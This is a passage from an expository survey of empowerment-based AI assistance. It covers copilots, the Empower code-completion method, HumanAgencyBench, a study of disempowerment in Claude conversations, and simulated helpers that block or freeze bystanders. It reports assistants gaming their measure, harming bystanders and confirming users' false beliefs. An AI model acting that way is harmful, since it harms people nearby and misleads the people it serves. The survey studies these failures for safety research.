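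Heitzig and Potham suggest a simple way to do this with their own measure. The AI starts by giving every possible goal the same weight and changes the weights as it learns about the person. If the pilot has 64 possible goals with equal weights, a copilot that blocks landing removes 1/64 of the total. Once the copilot is 90% sure that she wants to land, blocking the landing removes 90%. The faster the weights change, the more the AI behaves like an ordinary assistant that pursues what it thinks she wants, and the less it protects her other options.

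This would probably stop the hovering, and it fits Cannell's plan to learn people's short-term wants and use empowerment for the long term. However, Byrnes suspects that if the learned part were good enough, the empowerment part would become unnecessary or even harmful. An AI whose goal was human flourishing could work out that people need money, health and freedom, and would have no reason to stop them using these things. Empowerment is most useful as a safeguard while the AI's knowledge of people's goals is still poor.

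That is also when the AI is most likely to misjudge whether someone has made up her mind. If the pilot is circling because she has seen a boulder between the flags, a copilot that is 90% sure she wants to land there may force her to land on the boulder. A copilot that maximised her options would let her keep circling, but would also stop her from landing once she had found a better place.

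## A coding assistant trained to leave the decisions to the programmer

One proposal by Vivek Myers and colleagues for making an assistant pay more attention to a person's goals later became the basis for a way to train language models, AI systems that predict and write text.

### The influence people actually use

In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers and colleagues call their measure effective empowerment. Ordinary empowerment is a maximum over all the ways a person could act, whereas effective empowerment is the information that her actions carry into the future when she acts as she normally does. In state $s_t$ it is

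$$I(a^H_t;\, s^+ \mid s_t)$$

where $a^H_t$ is her action and $s^+$ is the state at a randomly chosen later moment. The assistant tries to maximise the discounted sum of this quantity over time.

Suppose someone has two buttons that reliably produce different outcomes. Her empowerment is 1 bit however she uses them. Her effective empowerment is 1 bit if she presses each button half the time, 0.47 bits if she presses the left one nine times in ten, and zero if she always presses the left one. An assistant trained to increase effective empowerment therefore gains nothing by adding buttons she will ignore, but it also has no reason to protect an emergency exit she has never used.

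Myers and colleagues proved that effective empowerment sets a minimum for a person's average reward across the goals she might have. The proof assumes that empowerment is measured over a long enough period, that she can eventually reach every state, and that her possible goals are spread evenly over the states. Human goals are not spread evenly, which weakens this result as it weakened the case for POWER. The minimum also applies only to the average, so she could still obtain little reward for the goal she actually has.

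To estimate the measure, they trained neural networks to recognise which later states tend to follow which actions. On a grid like Du and colleagues', with two blocks, the new helper did about as well as the old one. With more blocks, it did much better than the old one, which did worse than a helper that moved at random. They also tested the new helper in *Overcooked*, a cooking game, with a simulated cook trained to imitate human players. In one cramped kitchen it scored 91, compared with 69 for a random helper, 39 for one that inferred the cook's reward and 5 for Du and colleagues' method. In another kitchen it waited until the cook put an onion in an empty pot and then added one to the same pot, although a different pot was nearly full. They did not test it with real people.

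### Where the assistant stops writing

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to code completion, in which an assistant suggests the next part of a program and the programmer accepts or rejects it. A long suggestion is often only partly right, so the programmer has to read it all and delete what is wrong. The paper's method, Empower, trains the assistant to write the predictable code and leave the rest to the programmer.

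Training starts with finished programs. The procedure cuts a program at some point, and a language model acting as a judge estimates the probability of the text that actually came next. It works in tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word or a bracket. Empower keeps the longest stretch of $i$ tokens for which

$$-\log_2 \hat{\pi}(\ell_{n+1:n+i} \mid \ell_{1:n}) < \eta$$

Here $\ell_{1:n}$ is the program up to the cut, $\ell_{n+1:n+i}$ is the stretch that follows it, $\hat{\pi}$ is the judge's probability and $\eta$ is a threshold that the designers choose. The left-hand side measures surprise in bits. It is 0 for text to which the judge gave a probability of 1, and 1 for text to which it gave a probability of 50%, and it adds up from token to token. The assistant then learns to suggest the stretch that Empower kept.

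Suppose the program up to the cut is:

```python
scores = [71, 88, 64]
for i in range(
```

The original program went on to print each score. With invented probabilities, and some tokens grouped together, the calculation might run as follows:

| What came next | Probability | Total surprise (bits) |
|---|---:|---:|
| `len(` | 96% | 0.06 |
| `scores` | 97% | 0.10 |
| `)):` | 99% | 0.12 |
| new line and indent | 99% | 0.13 |
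| `print(` | 30% | 1.87 |
| `scores[i])` | 80% | 2.19 |

In their experiments with simulated programmers, Ellis and colleagues set the threshold at 0.32 bits, which allows only stretches of code to which the judge assigns a probability above 80%. The assistant would learn to finish the first line of the loop and stop before `print(`, because the programmer might want to add up or change the scores instead.

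The study with real people used a threshold of 4 bits, which allows anything more than about 6% likely. The whole example falls under that threshold, so the assistant would learn to write the `print` line as well. The researchers chose 4 bits because participants in a pilot study tended to prefer it. So although the method needs no human feedback to train the assistant, human feedback determined how much the assistant would decide in this study.

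The judge saw only the code written so far, not the problem the program was meant to solve. A capable judge that saw the problem might have predicted much of the solution, and the assistant would then have learned to write those parts too.

### Why predictable text counts as low influence

If you already know what a programmer will type next, watching her type it tells you nothing new about how the program will turn out. Ellis and colleagues express this with a version of effective empowerment that considers only her next action:

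$$I(\ell^H_{n+1};\ell^+ \mid \ell_{1:n}) = H(\ell^H_{n+1} \mid \ell_{1:n}) - H(\ell^H_{n+1} \mid \ell^+,\ell_{1:n})$$

The first term on the right is the uncertainty about what she will type next, and the second is the uncertainty that would remain after seeing the later program, $\ell^+$. The second term can't be negative, so her influence can't exceed the first. If her next token is nearly certain, her effective empowerment at that point is close to zero, and she loses little when an assistant types the token for her.

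This upper limit always holds, but Empower can't calculate it exactly because nobody knows the true probabilities of what the programmer might write. Instead, it estimates the limit from the probability the judge assigns to the text she actually wrote. This works if the judge predicts her well and one example is a good enough guide to the average.

Suppose a programmer is equally likely to sort a list upwards or downwards, but the judge assigns a 99% probability to upwards. Her choice carries up to 1 bit. The judge's surprise averages 3.3 bits, which is still above the true value, as it would be for any judge. But whenever she does sort upwards, the surprise is only 0.01 bits. Empower then treats an open choice as predictable, and the assistant learns to make it for her.

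The limit also doesn't depend on how much a choice matters. Whether a programmer will call a variable `i`, `k` or `index` is hard to predict, so Empower may leave the name to her, although the program will run the same way whichever name she picks. If programmers write `<` 99% of the time at a given point in a program and `<=` otherwise, the choice carries at most 0.08 bits, even if the wrong symbol makes the program crash.

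Improving the judge doesn't remove the difficulty. A judge that could predict a programmer perfectly would have no uncertainty about her code, so Empower would train the assistant to write her whole program. She may not mind if the assistant guesses right, but people who value making a decision themselves usually still value it even if someone else could have predicted the result.

### Tests with simulated programmers

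Ellis and colleagues trained their assistants on attempted solutions to 4,138 questions from Codeforces, a competitive programming site. A language model, Gemma 3 27B, had written the solutions, and it also played the programmer in the main tests. In each round the assistant made a suggestion, which Gemma accepted or rejected before adding up to ten tokens of its own. They measured how many of 554 programming problems it solved with each of three small language models as the assistant:

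| Version of the assistant | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Empower | 17.6% | 17.8% | 17.0% |
| Trained to write the next 10 tokens | 6.2% | 10.1% | 10.1% |
| Trained to write the next 20 tokens | 7.0% | 8.6% | 8.8% |
| Untrained | 6.4% | 9.2% | 8.6% |
| Untrained, limited to 10 tokens | 6.4% | 9.0% | 6.2% |

Limiting the untrained assistant's suggestions to ten tokens didn't help, so short suggestions alone did not produce the gain. Empower also did best on a measure that gives a correct program a lower score the more the programmer had to read and write.

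When a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, played the programmer, Empower again came first with all three assistants. With Qwen3 8B, however, Empower solved 21.8% of the problems and the untrained assistant with the ten-token limit solved 19.8%, a gap about as large as each figure's standard error.

Ellis and colleagues' abstract reports that Empower raised the success rate by an average of 192% over a trained baseline. Their detailed results show a gain that large in only one of the six pairings of assistant and programmer. The gains over the assistant trained to write the next 20 tokens range from 31% to 191% and average about 107%. The abstract of the 2026 conference version of *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* omits the 192% figure.

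The results also don't include a score for the simulated programmer working alone, so they show that Empower was better than the other assistants, but not how much better it was than no assistant.

### Eighteen people and two puzzles

Eighteen people then tried the method. Each worked on one of two Python problems, such as simulating a player who walks around a grid and must avoid lava. They spent 25 minutes without an assistant and then 15 minutes on the same problem with each of two assistants. One was Llama 3.1 8B trained with Empower, and the other was the same model without that training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. Neither the participants nor the researchers knew which was which.

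| | Empower | Untrained, up to 20 tokens |
|---|---:|---:|
| Participants who would most enjoy using it | 14 | 4 |
| Participants who found it more relevant | 11 | 7 |
| Suggestions per participant | 208 | 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

If people had no preference between the assistants, there would be about a 1.5% chance of at least 14 of 18 choosing Empower. The difference in relevance could easily be due to chance, but the differences in acceptance and deletion were statistically significant.

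Empower had a higher acceptance rate, but people accepted fewer of its suggestions. The figures work out at about 17 per person, compared with 21 for the other assistant. The main benefit was that Empower interrupted people less, with about 190 unwanted suggestions each instead of 310.

The acceptance rates also cast doubt on the simulations. Gemma accepted 67% of the suggestions from the same model trained with Empower, although with the stricter threshold. Its instructions were to accept any suggestion that introduced no bugs and moved the solution forward or improved the code. Real programmers ignored most suggestions, including many that were probably correct.

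Ellis and colleagues do not report how many participants solved their problem with each assistant. A comparison would have been hard to interpret, because everyone had already worked on their problem for 25 minutes. The study is therefore good evidence that programmers find this kind of assistant less annoying, but weaker evidence that it makes them more capable.

### Beyond the next line

Empower gives an assistant a useful rule for when to stop, but the rule doesn't depend on the theory of empowerment. *From Guessing to Placeholding* (2026) derives a similar threshold from the effort of editing. When the next piece of code is too uncertain, its assistant doesn't guess but leaves a placeholder for the programmer to fill in. In a trial with 1.8 million real interactions, this reduced editing actions and time by 31% to 37%. This is much stronger evidence than a study of 18 people. It supports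 stopping at uncertain points as a way to save work, whether or not stopping preserves anyone's options.

Code completion also avoids most of the problems of the landing copilot. Empower takes into account only the programmer's next action, so the question of whether she should give up options now to have more later doesn't arise. She can reject a suggestion with one key. She and the assistant have no conflicting interests, and no one else is affected. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025), by contrast, describes helpers that reduce a bystander's influence.

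The assistant also had little opportunity to game the measure. Empower selected all the training examples in advance, and the assistant only learned to imitate them. An AI that maximised effective empowerment by trial and error could look for other ways to raise it, such as making people's behaviour more erratic, because unpredictable actions can carry more information. Myers and colleagues warn that an assistant could also game the measure by restricting what it can observe. They point out that reversing one sign in their method would produce an assistant that minimises a person's influence.

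Researchers can also apply the measure to the AI itself. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* does this with recordings of AI agents' behaviour, and finds that more empowered agents perform better. Ellis and colleagues acknowledge that an assistant trained to empower itself would be a general power-seeking agent, but think their method doesn't pose this risk because it is designed for collaboration.

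### Scoring how an assistant treats people

A code-completion assistant can leave a decision to the programmer by suggesting nothing, but an assistant in a conversation has to reply. Researchers have tried to judge whether these replies leave people in charge.

Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HumanAgencyBench*, define human agency as a person's capacity to deliberately shape their future by acting in their environment. They tested 25 language models on six kinds of behaviour that they believe support it. Another model, GPT-4.1, wrote 500 messages from imaginary users for each kind. A third, o3, marked the replies by starting at ten points and making deductions. The average scores were:

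| Behaviour | What the assistant should do | Average score |
|---|---|---:|
| Ask clarifying questions | Ask for crucial information that the user left out | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Respect an unusual value, such as a love of palindromes | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Point out a false claim in the user's message | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Leave a major life decision to the user | 39.2% |
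| Encourage learning | Guide a student without giving the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Decline to become the user's partner or professional adviser | 33.0% |

In one test, a statistics student asked for help understanding why a number in her analysis kept falling, but didn't want a direct explanation. A reply with guiding questions and a suggested experiment scored 10, while one that explained the answer scored 0.

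Anthropic's models had the highest overall scores of any developer's but the lowest for avoiding value manipulation, at 25.1%. Its Claude 3.5 models scored about 90% or more for maintaining social boundaries, while its later Claude 4 models scored between 12% and 24%.

Some of these scores reward an assistant for removing an option, so they don't simply count the options a user has. If a user asks an AI to choose between two jobs and it agrees, she has one more way to decide, and she can still ignore its choice. Sturgeon and colleagues give the higher score to an assistant that leaves the choice to her, because they think people should be the source of their important actions. Similarly, they penalise an assistant that agrees to be someone's boyfriend, because they fear this would encourage dependence.

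These judgements about which kinds of agency matter may be sensible, but people don't fully agree on them. When 468 people assessed 900 of the replies, a typical person agreed only weakly with the others' average, at 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Agreement between the model o3 and the human average was higher, at 0.58. Sturgeon and colleagues advise developers not to train models to maximise the scores.

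A simpler approach is to rate who is in charge of the work. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) applies a five-level scale to about 250,000 conversations. It classifies 72% as led by the person with help from the AI, and 18% as done by the AI alone or with minimal human input. But someone can lead a conversation and still use it to hand her judgement over to the AI.

### When people hand over their judgement

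Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, from one week in December 2025. They consider a person disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements are not really her own, or her actions conflict with her values. A conversation rarely reveals all this, so they mainly measured its potential to disempower her. One version of Claude removed conversations where disempowerment was barely relevant, such as purely technical ones, and a more capable version rated that potential in the rest from "none" to "severe".

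Severe cases were rare: Anthropic estimates about 1 in 1,300 conversations for distorted beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Mild cases of each kind occurred in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations. In some severe cases, Claude confirmed a user's belief that a conspiracy was following them. In others, it wrote out full messages for users to send to romantic partners, and a few users who sent them later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". In 0.048% of conversations, Sharma and colleagues found signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018% they found signs that the user had acted against their own values. They expect the true rates to be higher, because people may not notice the problem or return to report it.

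The study measures what happens to people rather than what they are able to do. Sharma and colleagues imagine someone who wants to protect a forest but has little time, so she asks an AI to draft her comment on a plan to clear it. If the draft misrepresents her position and she submits it, she has been disempowered under the study's definition, even though she could still have written her own comment. By the same definition, a prisoner who understands his situation and acts on his values is empowered within it, despite having very few options. Sharma and colleagues leave for future research how AI might narrow the actions available to people.

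They also found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Approval fell below the usual rate when there were signs that people had acted against their values or adopted judgements that were not their own, but not when they had adopted false beliefs. These findings weaken the most quoted result from the Empower study, that 14 of 18 people preferred the assistant, because people may also enjoy an assistant that takes decisions away from them. The number of characters participants had to delete is probably better evidence that Empower respected their intentions.

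Potential for disempowerment was also least common in software development, the kind of work for which Ellis and colleagues designed Empower. Fewer than 1% of conversations about software development had moderate or severe potential, compared with about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle. Predictability is a worse guide to what an assistant should write in personal matters. If someone is writing to a former partner, a language model may assign a high probability to "I miss you" because many people have written it in similar messages. An assistant trained with Empower could then add that sentence, even though it was the one the writer most needed to decide on herself.

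## Helpers that share a space with several agents

A robot in a kitchen or a hospital ward changes what everybody nearby can do, including people it isn't there to help, whereas a coding assistant's suggestions affect hardly anyone except the programmer. Researchers have tested option-maximising helpers in simulated shared spaces, at first with one agent to help and later adding a bystander whose options did not count towards the helper's objective.

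### Estimating choice by watching

In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning Without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) trained helpers to give another agent, the leader, as much choice as possible. The leader is also a computer program, and in most of the tests it has already learned to pursue a goal. The helper can see where the leader is but gets no reward when the leader succeeds. Franzmeyer and colleagues argue from instrumental convergence that more choice will help with most goals, but they accept that it may not help a particular leader.

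They measure choice in three ways. Let $P(s')$ be the probability that the leader, behaving as it normally does, will be in state $s'$ after $n$ steps. Discrete choice is the number of states it might be in:

$$DC = \big|\{s' : P(s') > 0\}\big|$$

Entropic choice is how uncertain an observer would be about which of those states the leader will end up in:

$$EC = -\sum_{s'} P(s')\,\log_2 P(s')$$

Immediate choice applies the same formula to the leader's next action, where $\pi(a)$ is the probability that it takes action $a$:

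$$IC = -\sum_{a} \pi(a)\,\log_2 \pi(a)$$

Suppose the leader is at a junction and could be in any of four rooms three steps later. Its discrete choice is 4. If it is equally likely to enter each room, its entropic choice is 2 bits. If it heads for one room 85% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time, its entropic choice falls to 0.85 bits, although it can still reach all four rooms. Entropic and immediate choice therefore fall when the leader decides where to go. A helper that maximised either could raise its score by making the leader less sure where to go.

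Entropic choice also includes variation due to chance. A sailor adrift in a storm could end up in many places, so her entropic choice is high even if she can't steer. Empowerment would subtract the uncertainty that remains once we know what she did. Franzmeyer and colleagues still prefer their own measures because the helper can estimate the leader's choice just by recording what the leader does. To calculate the leader's empowerment, the helper would need a list of the leader's possible actions and a simulator in which to try them.

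A state includes the helper's position, so a helper could also increase the number of possible states by wandering about. Franzmeyer and colleagues prevent this by measuring the leader's choice with the helper's course of action held fixed. In the grid experiments, they simplify further by assuming that the helper will stay where it is for the next $n$ steps.

### A door and a dead end

In one test, the leader is on the left of a closed door and an apple is on the right. The door stays open only while the helper stands on a switch. In another test, the door is always open and the apple is at the end of a narrow passage, so the helper only has to keep out of the way.

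Franzmeyer and colleagues tried horizons of 1, 3 and 12 steps, the last of which was effectively unlimited on such a small grid. They also varied the helper's discount factor between 0.1 and 0.7. The horizon determines how far ahead the leader's choice is measured from each state, while the discount factor determines how much weight the helper gives to the leader's choice in later states. With longer horizons and the higher discount factor, the helper stood on the switch in the first test and stayed well away from the passage in the second. Discrete and entropic choice led to the same behaviour. The results were also the same when the leader and the helper learned together from scratch.

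With a short horizon and the high discount factor, the helper stood in the entrance to the passage and kept the leader away from the apple. In open space, the leader can move to four neighbouring squares or stay put, so it has five possible positions after one step. It has three in the passage and two at the far end. A helper that measures choice only one step ahead, but gives weight to the leader's later scores, therefore has a reason to keep the leader out of the passage.

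A longer horizon reverses this. Suppose a room of 12 squares opens onto a passage of three, and no two agents can occupy the same square. If the helper stands in a corner of the room, the leader can eventually reach 14 squares. If the helper stands on the first square of the passage, the leader can reach only 12. Blocking the passage therefore reduces the leader's options, while letting the leader in does not, because it can come back out.

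But this works only because the leader can come back. If the passage had a one-way door, a longer horizon would give the helper an even stronger reason to block it, as with the copilot that preferred hovering to landing. Franzmeyer and colleagues could also tell which settings worked because they knew the leader wanted the apple. They suggest that constraining the helper's objective might prevent the failure, but they did not test this.

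Franzmeyer and colleagues ran the same tests with Du and colleagues' method. A helper using this method opened the door at horizons of two to five steps but kept the passage clear only at horizons of one or two, so only a two-step horizon worked in both tests. Franzmeyer and colleagues suspect that the method behaved erratically because its estimate mixes the helper's empowerment with the leader's. A helper rewarded whenever the leader got the apple succeeded in both tests.

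### Apples and a game of tag

In the next task, a foraging game, two agents could eat an apple only by standing on different sides of it at once. Estimating where the leader might be many steps later would have taken too much computation, so Franzmeyer and colleagues used immediate choice. They first checked whether immediate choice was higher when the leader did better. When the leader's partner moved at random, the leader's immediate choice averaged 19% of the maximum, and the leader earned 4% of the possible reward. With a cooperative partner, the figures were 55% and 94%.

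This alone would not have answered Turing's objection to Slater that a sign of doing well is not necessarily worth maximising. But Franzmeyer and colleagues then trained a new helper to maximise the leader's immediate choice. The leader received about as much reward as with a helper trained directly on that reward, and far more than with a helper that moved at random or one trained to explore.

A leader waiting beside an apple has low immediate choice because it wants to stay there. Once the helper arrives and they eat the apple, the leader can head for any of the others, so its next move becomes harder to predict. The helper therefore raised its score by giving the leader what it wanted. This incentive might disappear in a game without another apple to move on to.

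The helper also had more information about the leader's goal than the paper's aim suggests. Franzmeyer and colleagues calculated immediate choice directly from the leader's neural network, which had learned from the rewards for eating apples, so its probabilities reflected the expected reward of each move. An assistant for people would have to estimate immediate choice from their behaviour.

In the game of tag, three chasers pursue a leader, and three helpers try to protect it. Again the leader had more immediate choice when it was doing well (57% of the maximum) than when it was doing badly (27%). It has the most choice when it has several ways to escape. Helpers that maximised the leader's choice learned to move into the chasers' paths, and the chasers caught the leader less often than with any of the alternatives.

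These helpers did better than ones trained on the leader's own reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues think this is because the leader's reward changes mainly when a chaser catches it. The amount of choice it has changes at every step, which gives the helpers more to learn from. If so, the result shows that choice is a convenient training signal, but not that it is a better aim than the leader's safety.

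The helpers protected the leader by restricting the chasers, who could not see them. That is acceptable in a game of tag, but the helpers' objective did not include the chasers' options, and it would not include those of a harmless passer-by on the same path either.

### Blocking the bystander

*When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) introduces Disempower-Grid, a collection of simulated grids for studying what happens to a bystander when an assistant helps a user. Each grid has walls and movable boxes, and contains a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander each earn a point for reaching their own goal square, after which a new goal usually appears elsewhere. Neither gains or loses anything when the other scores. An assistant that maximises the user's empowerment doesn't know where either of them wants to go.

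The revised paper, *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, defines disempowerment by comparing two assistants in the same grid. Let $J_B(\pi)$ be the bystander's empowerment, added up over time with a discount, when the assistant behaves according to $\pi$. An assistant with learned behaviour $\pi_A$ disempowers the bystander if

$$J_B(\pi_{\text{ref}}) - J_B(\pi_A) > 0$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the behaviour of a reference assistant, such as one that moves at random. Empowerment here means the influence of the bystander's own actions. If the assistant could wheel him anywhere in the building but he couldn't affect where it took him, every room would still be within reach, but his empowerment would be zero.

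To estimate someone's empowerment, the program simulates each of their possible next moves many times, has everyone move at random afterwards, and records where that person ends up. The score is high if the final square depends strongly on the first move. It covers only a small part of a person's freedom. Because the assistant also moves at random in these simulations, the estimate reflects a box already blocking a hallway but not the assistant's habit of putting one there.

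In one hand-designed layout, the user starts in a corner with boxes around her, and the bystander needs to use a narrow hallway. The assistant can push or pull adjacent boxes. It learned to free the user by pushing a box to the right, which shut the bystander in the hallway. It could have helped the user just as much by moving aside without pushing the box. But its score didn't depend on the bystander's position, so it gained nothing by choosing the harmless way or by pulling the box back afterwards.

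The researchers then changed what the assistant could do:

| Assistant's abilities | What happened in the example layout |
|---|---|
| Push or pull a neighbouring box | It blocked the hallway and left the box there |
| Only push a neighbouring box | It helped the user less but harmed the bystander about as much |
| Move any box without being physically present | It still disempowered the bystander |
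| Move any box and freeze the bystander for four steps | It learned to freeze him more and more often |

In each case, the bystander lost empowerment under all four objectives tested, which were based on the user's empowerment or choice. Limiting the assistant to pushing made it less useful but not much safer.

No one rewarded the assistant for freezing the bystander. It presumably learned to do this because a bystander who moves around can get in the user's way and make the results of her actions less predictable. Salge and Polani had noticed that robots that maximise their own empowerment have a similar reason to avoid unpredictable people, whereas this assistant made the bystander predictable.

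### Which layouts cause it

The researchers made 110 versions of the hallway layout by moving the goals and a key that each person had to collect first. The assistant disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway and the assistant couldn't push the box into the position that blocked it. The bystander was disempowered even when the two people had different goals, so the cause was that both needed the same narrow space and the assistant controlled who could use it.

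*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* also tests 400 randomly generated layouts with four kinds of assistant and two objectives: the user's empowerment, and her chance of reaching a goal that the assistant knows. The bystander lost empowerment in 27% to 96% of the layouts, depending on the assistant's abilities and objective. Even the lowest figure is substantial, so the problem isn't limited to assistants that maximise options. More capable assistants were not always worse for the bystander, and changing the objective made a large difference on the same layouts.

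These percentages don't measure how often the problem would arise in a real home or hospital. The program that generated the layouts searched for starting positions where the user had few ways to move, put boxes next to her, and placed the remaining boxes away from the bystander's shortest path. Moving boxes could therefore help the user a lot and harm the bystander a lot. The simulated bystander also couldn't move a box or ask anyone else to, and he didn't learn to avoid the assistant.

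The paper includes a theorem about when disempowerment occurs. It considers actions that increase the user's present and future empowerment while reducing the bystander's by at least $\delta_B$, compared with the reference assistant. Let $\eta$ measure how much more often the learned assistant takes such actions, and let $\epsilon$ be the most that the bystander could gain from everything else it does. The bystander loses overall if

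$$\eta\,\delta_B > \epsilon$$

For example, if the assistant takes three extra actions of this kind and the bystander loses at least half a bit from each, he loses at least 1.5 bits in total. He is worse off overall if he gains no more than 1 bit elsewhere. This is close to restating that he loses when his losses exceed his gains, and it doesn't identify the dangerous layouts in advance. But it shows that the problem can arise without a hallway or any physical space. The paper gives the example of a manager's scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms. The manager gains flexibility, but her colleagues find it harder to arrange their own work.

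### Adding the bystander's options

The obvious remedy is to count the bystander's options too. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* tests an assistant that maximises the sum

$$J_U(\pi_A) + J_B(\pi_A)$$

where $J_U$ is the user's empowerment over time. This is the test that comes closest to the proposal to maximise everyone's options, although the sum leaves out the assistant's own.

The paper calls this joint empowerment and traces it to van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication*. Their measure was slightly different. Instead of adding up separate scores, they calculated how much information all the agents' actions together could carry into the next state:

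$$\mathcal{E}^J(s_t) = \max_{\omega}\, I(s_{t+1};\, \mathbf{a}_t \mid s_t)$$

Here $\mathbf{a}_t$ is the combination of everyone's actions and $\omega$ is a way of choosing them. Suppose two people stand at opposite ends of a staircase, each with a switch for the same light. If each assumes the other will flip her switch at random, neither has any influence alone, so their individual empowerments sum to zero. Together they control the light completely, so their joint empowerment is 1 bit. The joint measure treats the group as a single organism and doesn't depend on which member has the influence.

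Van der Heiden and colleagues added this score to the reward of agents already working towards a common goal. When three agents had to spread out over three landmarks, they succeeded 96% of the time, compared with 81% for the same kind of agents trained by a standard method. They collided in 13% of cases instead of 53%. Simulated cars also had fewer than half as many collisions at junctions. These results are good evidence that joint empowerment helps partners to coordinate, but they don't cover cases where one agent's freedom comes at another's expense.

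The Disempower-Grid researchers expected the sum to fail and were surprised by how well it protected the bystander. They tested it on the 106 layouts where the assistant had previously disempowered him. It raised his empowerment in 52% of them and had no significant effect in the rest, though a more detailed count gives 51 layouts with an increase and 55 without, or 48%. Where his empowerment rose, it was only about 2% higher than with an assistant that moved at random, so the gain came mostly from the assistant no longer harming him.

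Across the 106 layouts, the user's reward was significantly lower when the assistant also considered the bystander than when it considered only her, while the bystander's was significantly higher. In the example that the paper examines more closely, both still did better than with a random assistant. Whether this result counts as a success may therefore depend on whether one wants the assistant to be considerate of others or to help the user who bought it.

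### Why the conflict remains

An invented example shows what the sum can and can't do. Suppose the assistant has to move a box away from the user and can put it in one of three places:

| Where the box goes | User's empowerment (bits) | Bystander's empowerment (bits) | Sum |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The hallway exit | 3.0 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Close to the user | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| An empty alcove | 3.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 |

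An assistant that considers only the user is indifferent between the hallway exit and the alcove, so it may block the bystander without any benefit to the user. An assistant that maximises the sum of both people's opportunities chooses the alcove, which avoids harming the bystander and takes nothing from the user.

If there is no alcove, either the user or the bystander has to give something up. The assistant that maximises the sum of their scores puts the box close to the user, who loses a bit compared with what she could have had. If blocking the hallway gave her 4 bits instead of 3, the sum would favour blocking it again, and the bystander would be no better off than before. Adding the two scores gives the assistant a rule for deciding who loses, and giving the user's score extra weight would change the decision in some cases, but neither creates more space.

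Franzmeyer and colleagues tested a case with almost no such conflict. Each round, a helper receives one unit each of resources X, Y and Z and divides them between two consumers. One consumer uses only X and Y, and the other uses only Y and Z. Each picks between its two resources at random, so together they want an average of one unit of Y per round, which matches the supply. The consumers failed to get what they wanted about 34% of the time when the helper divided the resources at random, 7% to 8% of the time when it maximised their choice, and about 8% of the time when it learned from their actual preferences. Maximising both consumers' choice worked well because there was usually enough for both.

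More bystanders would make the sum harder to use. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* points out that the assistant would have to know each bystander's available actions, which is unrealistic in a busy building. The user's options would also make up less of the objective, falling from one of two terms with one bystander to one of a hundred with 99. The assistant would then mostly serve the other people in the building, and might rarely do anything for the user that inconvenienced even a few of them.

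### From companion to adversary

The assistant that blocked the hallway gave the bystander's options a weight of zero. Game researchers have experimented with positive and negative weights. In coupled empowerment, a computer-controlled character chooses the action with the highest expected value of

$$\alpha_{\text{own}}\,E_{\text{own}} + \alpha_{\text{player}}\,E_{\text{player}} + \alpha_{\text{transfer}}\,E_{\text{transfer}}$$

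$E_{\text{own}}$ is the character's own empowerment, $E_{\text{player}}$ is the player's, and $E_{\text{transfer}}$ is the character's influence over what the player perceives. The last term keeps the character close enough to affect the player.

The companion in the dungeon game that Salge and Polani describe works this way. Its designers, Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton, gave the player's empowerment a weight of 0.5, the companion's own empowerment 0.2 and the transfer term 0.3 (*Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*). When enemies threatened them both and the player was close to death, the companion sacrificed itself to save the player.

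Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius, in *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean*, then reversed the sign of the weight on the player's empowerment, setting it to −0.5. They also raised the weight on the character's own empowerment to 0.5 and lowered the transfer weight to 0.1, but the reversed sign made the character an adversary. On a platform surrounded by lava, it approached the player and got in the way. When it was able to push, it shoved the player into the lava and blocked every route back. They based these conclusions on watching the game and did not measure how often each behaviour occurred.

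The designers then gave the adversary the ability to heal the player, which enemies in games don't normally have, to see whether and how it would use it. It still pushed the player into the lava, but healed them just before death, though not enough for an escape. A living player gave the adversary something to control, which added to its own empowerment, while a player stuck in the lava had very little empowerment. When the designers reduced the weight on the adversary's own empowerment, it let the player die.

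## One score for the power of a whole population

The helpers that shared a space with several agents added those agents' scores together, sometimes with weights researchers had chosen by hand. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) looked for a better-founded way to score everyone's power together. They revised their formula in August 2026 and derived much of it from axioms, as Pattanaik and Xu had done for ranking menus by their number of options.

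An AI with this objective estimates how well each person could achieve each goal she might have. It combines those estimates into a score for each person, combines these scores into one for the whole population at the present moment, and then takes account of the future. It doesn't try to find out which goals people actually have.

### One person and one goal

A goal is any condition that someone might want the world to meet, such as a house standing on a particular field. The AI calculates her goal-attainment capability, $C$, by working backwards from the states that meet the goal:

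$$C(s,g)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if state } s \text{ meets goal } g\\ 0 & \text{if it does not, and } s \text{ is a final state}\\ \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[C(s',g)\big] & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $s'$ is the next state, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over what might happen, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor just below 1. If she has a 90% chance of getting the house in exactly ten steps and $\gamma$ is 0.99, her capability is $0.9 \times 0.99^{10} \approx 0.81$.

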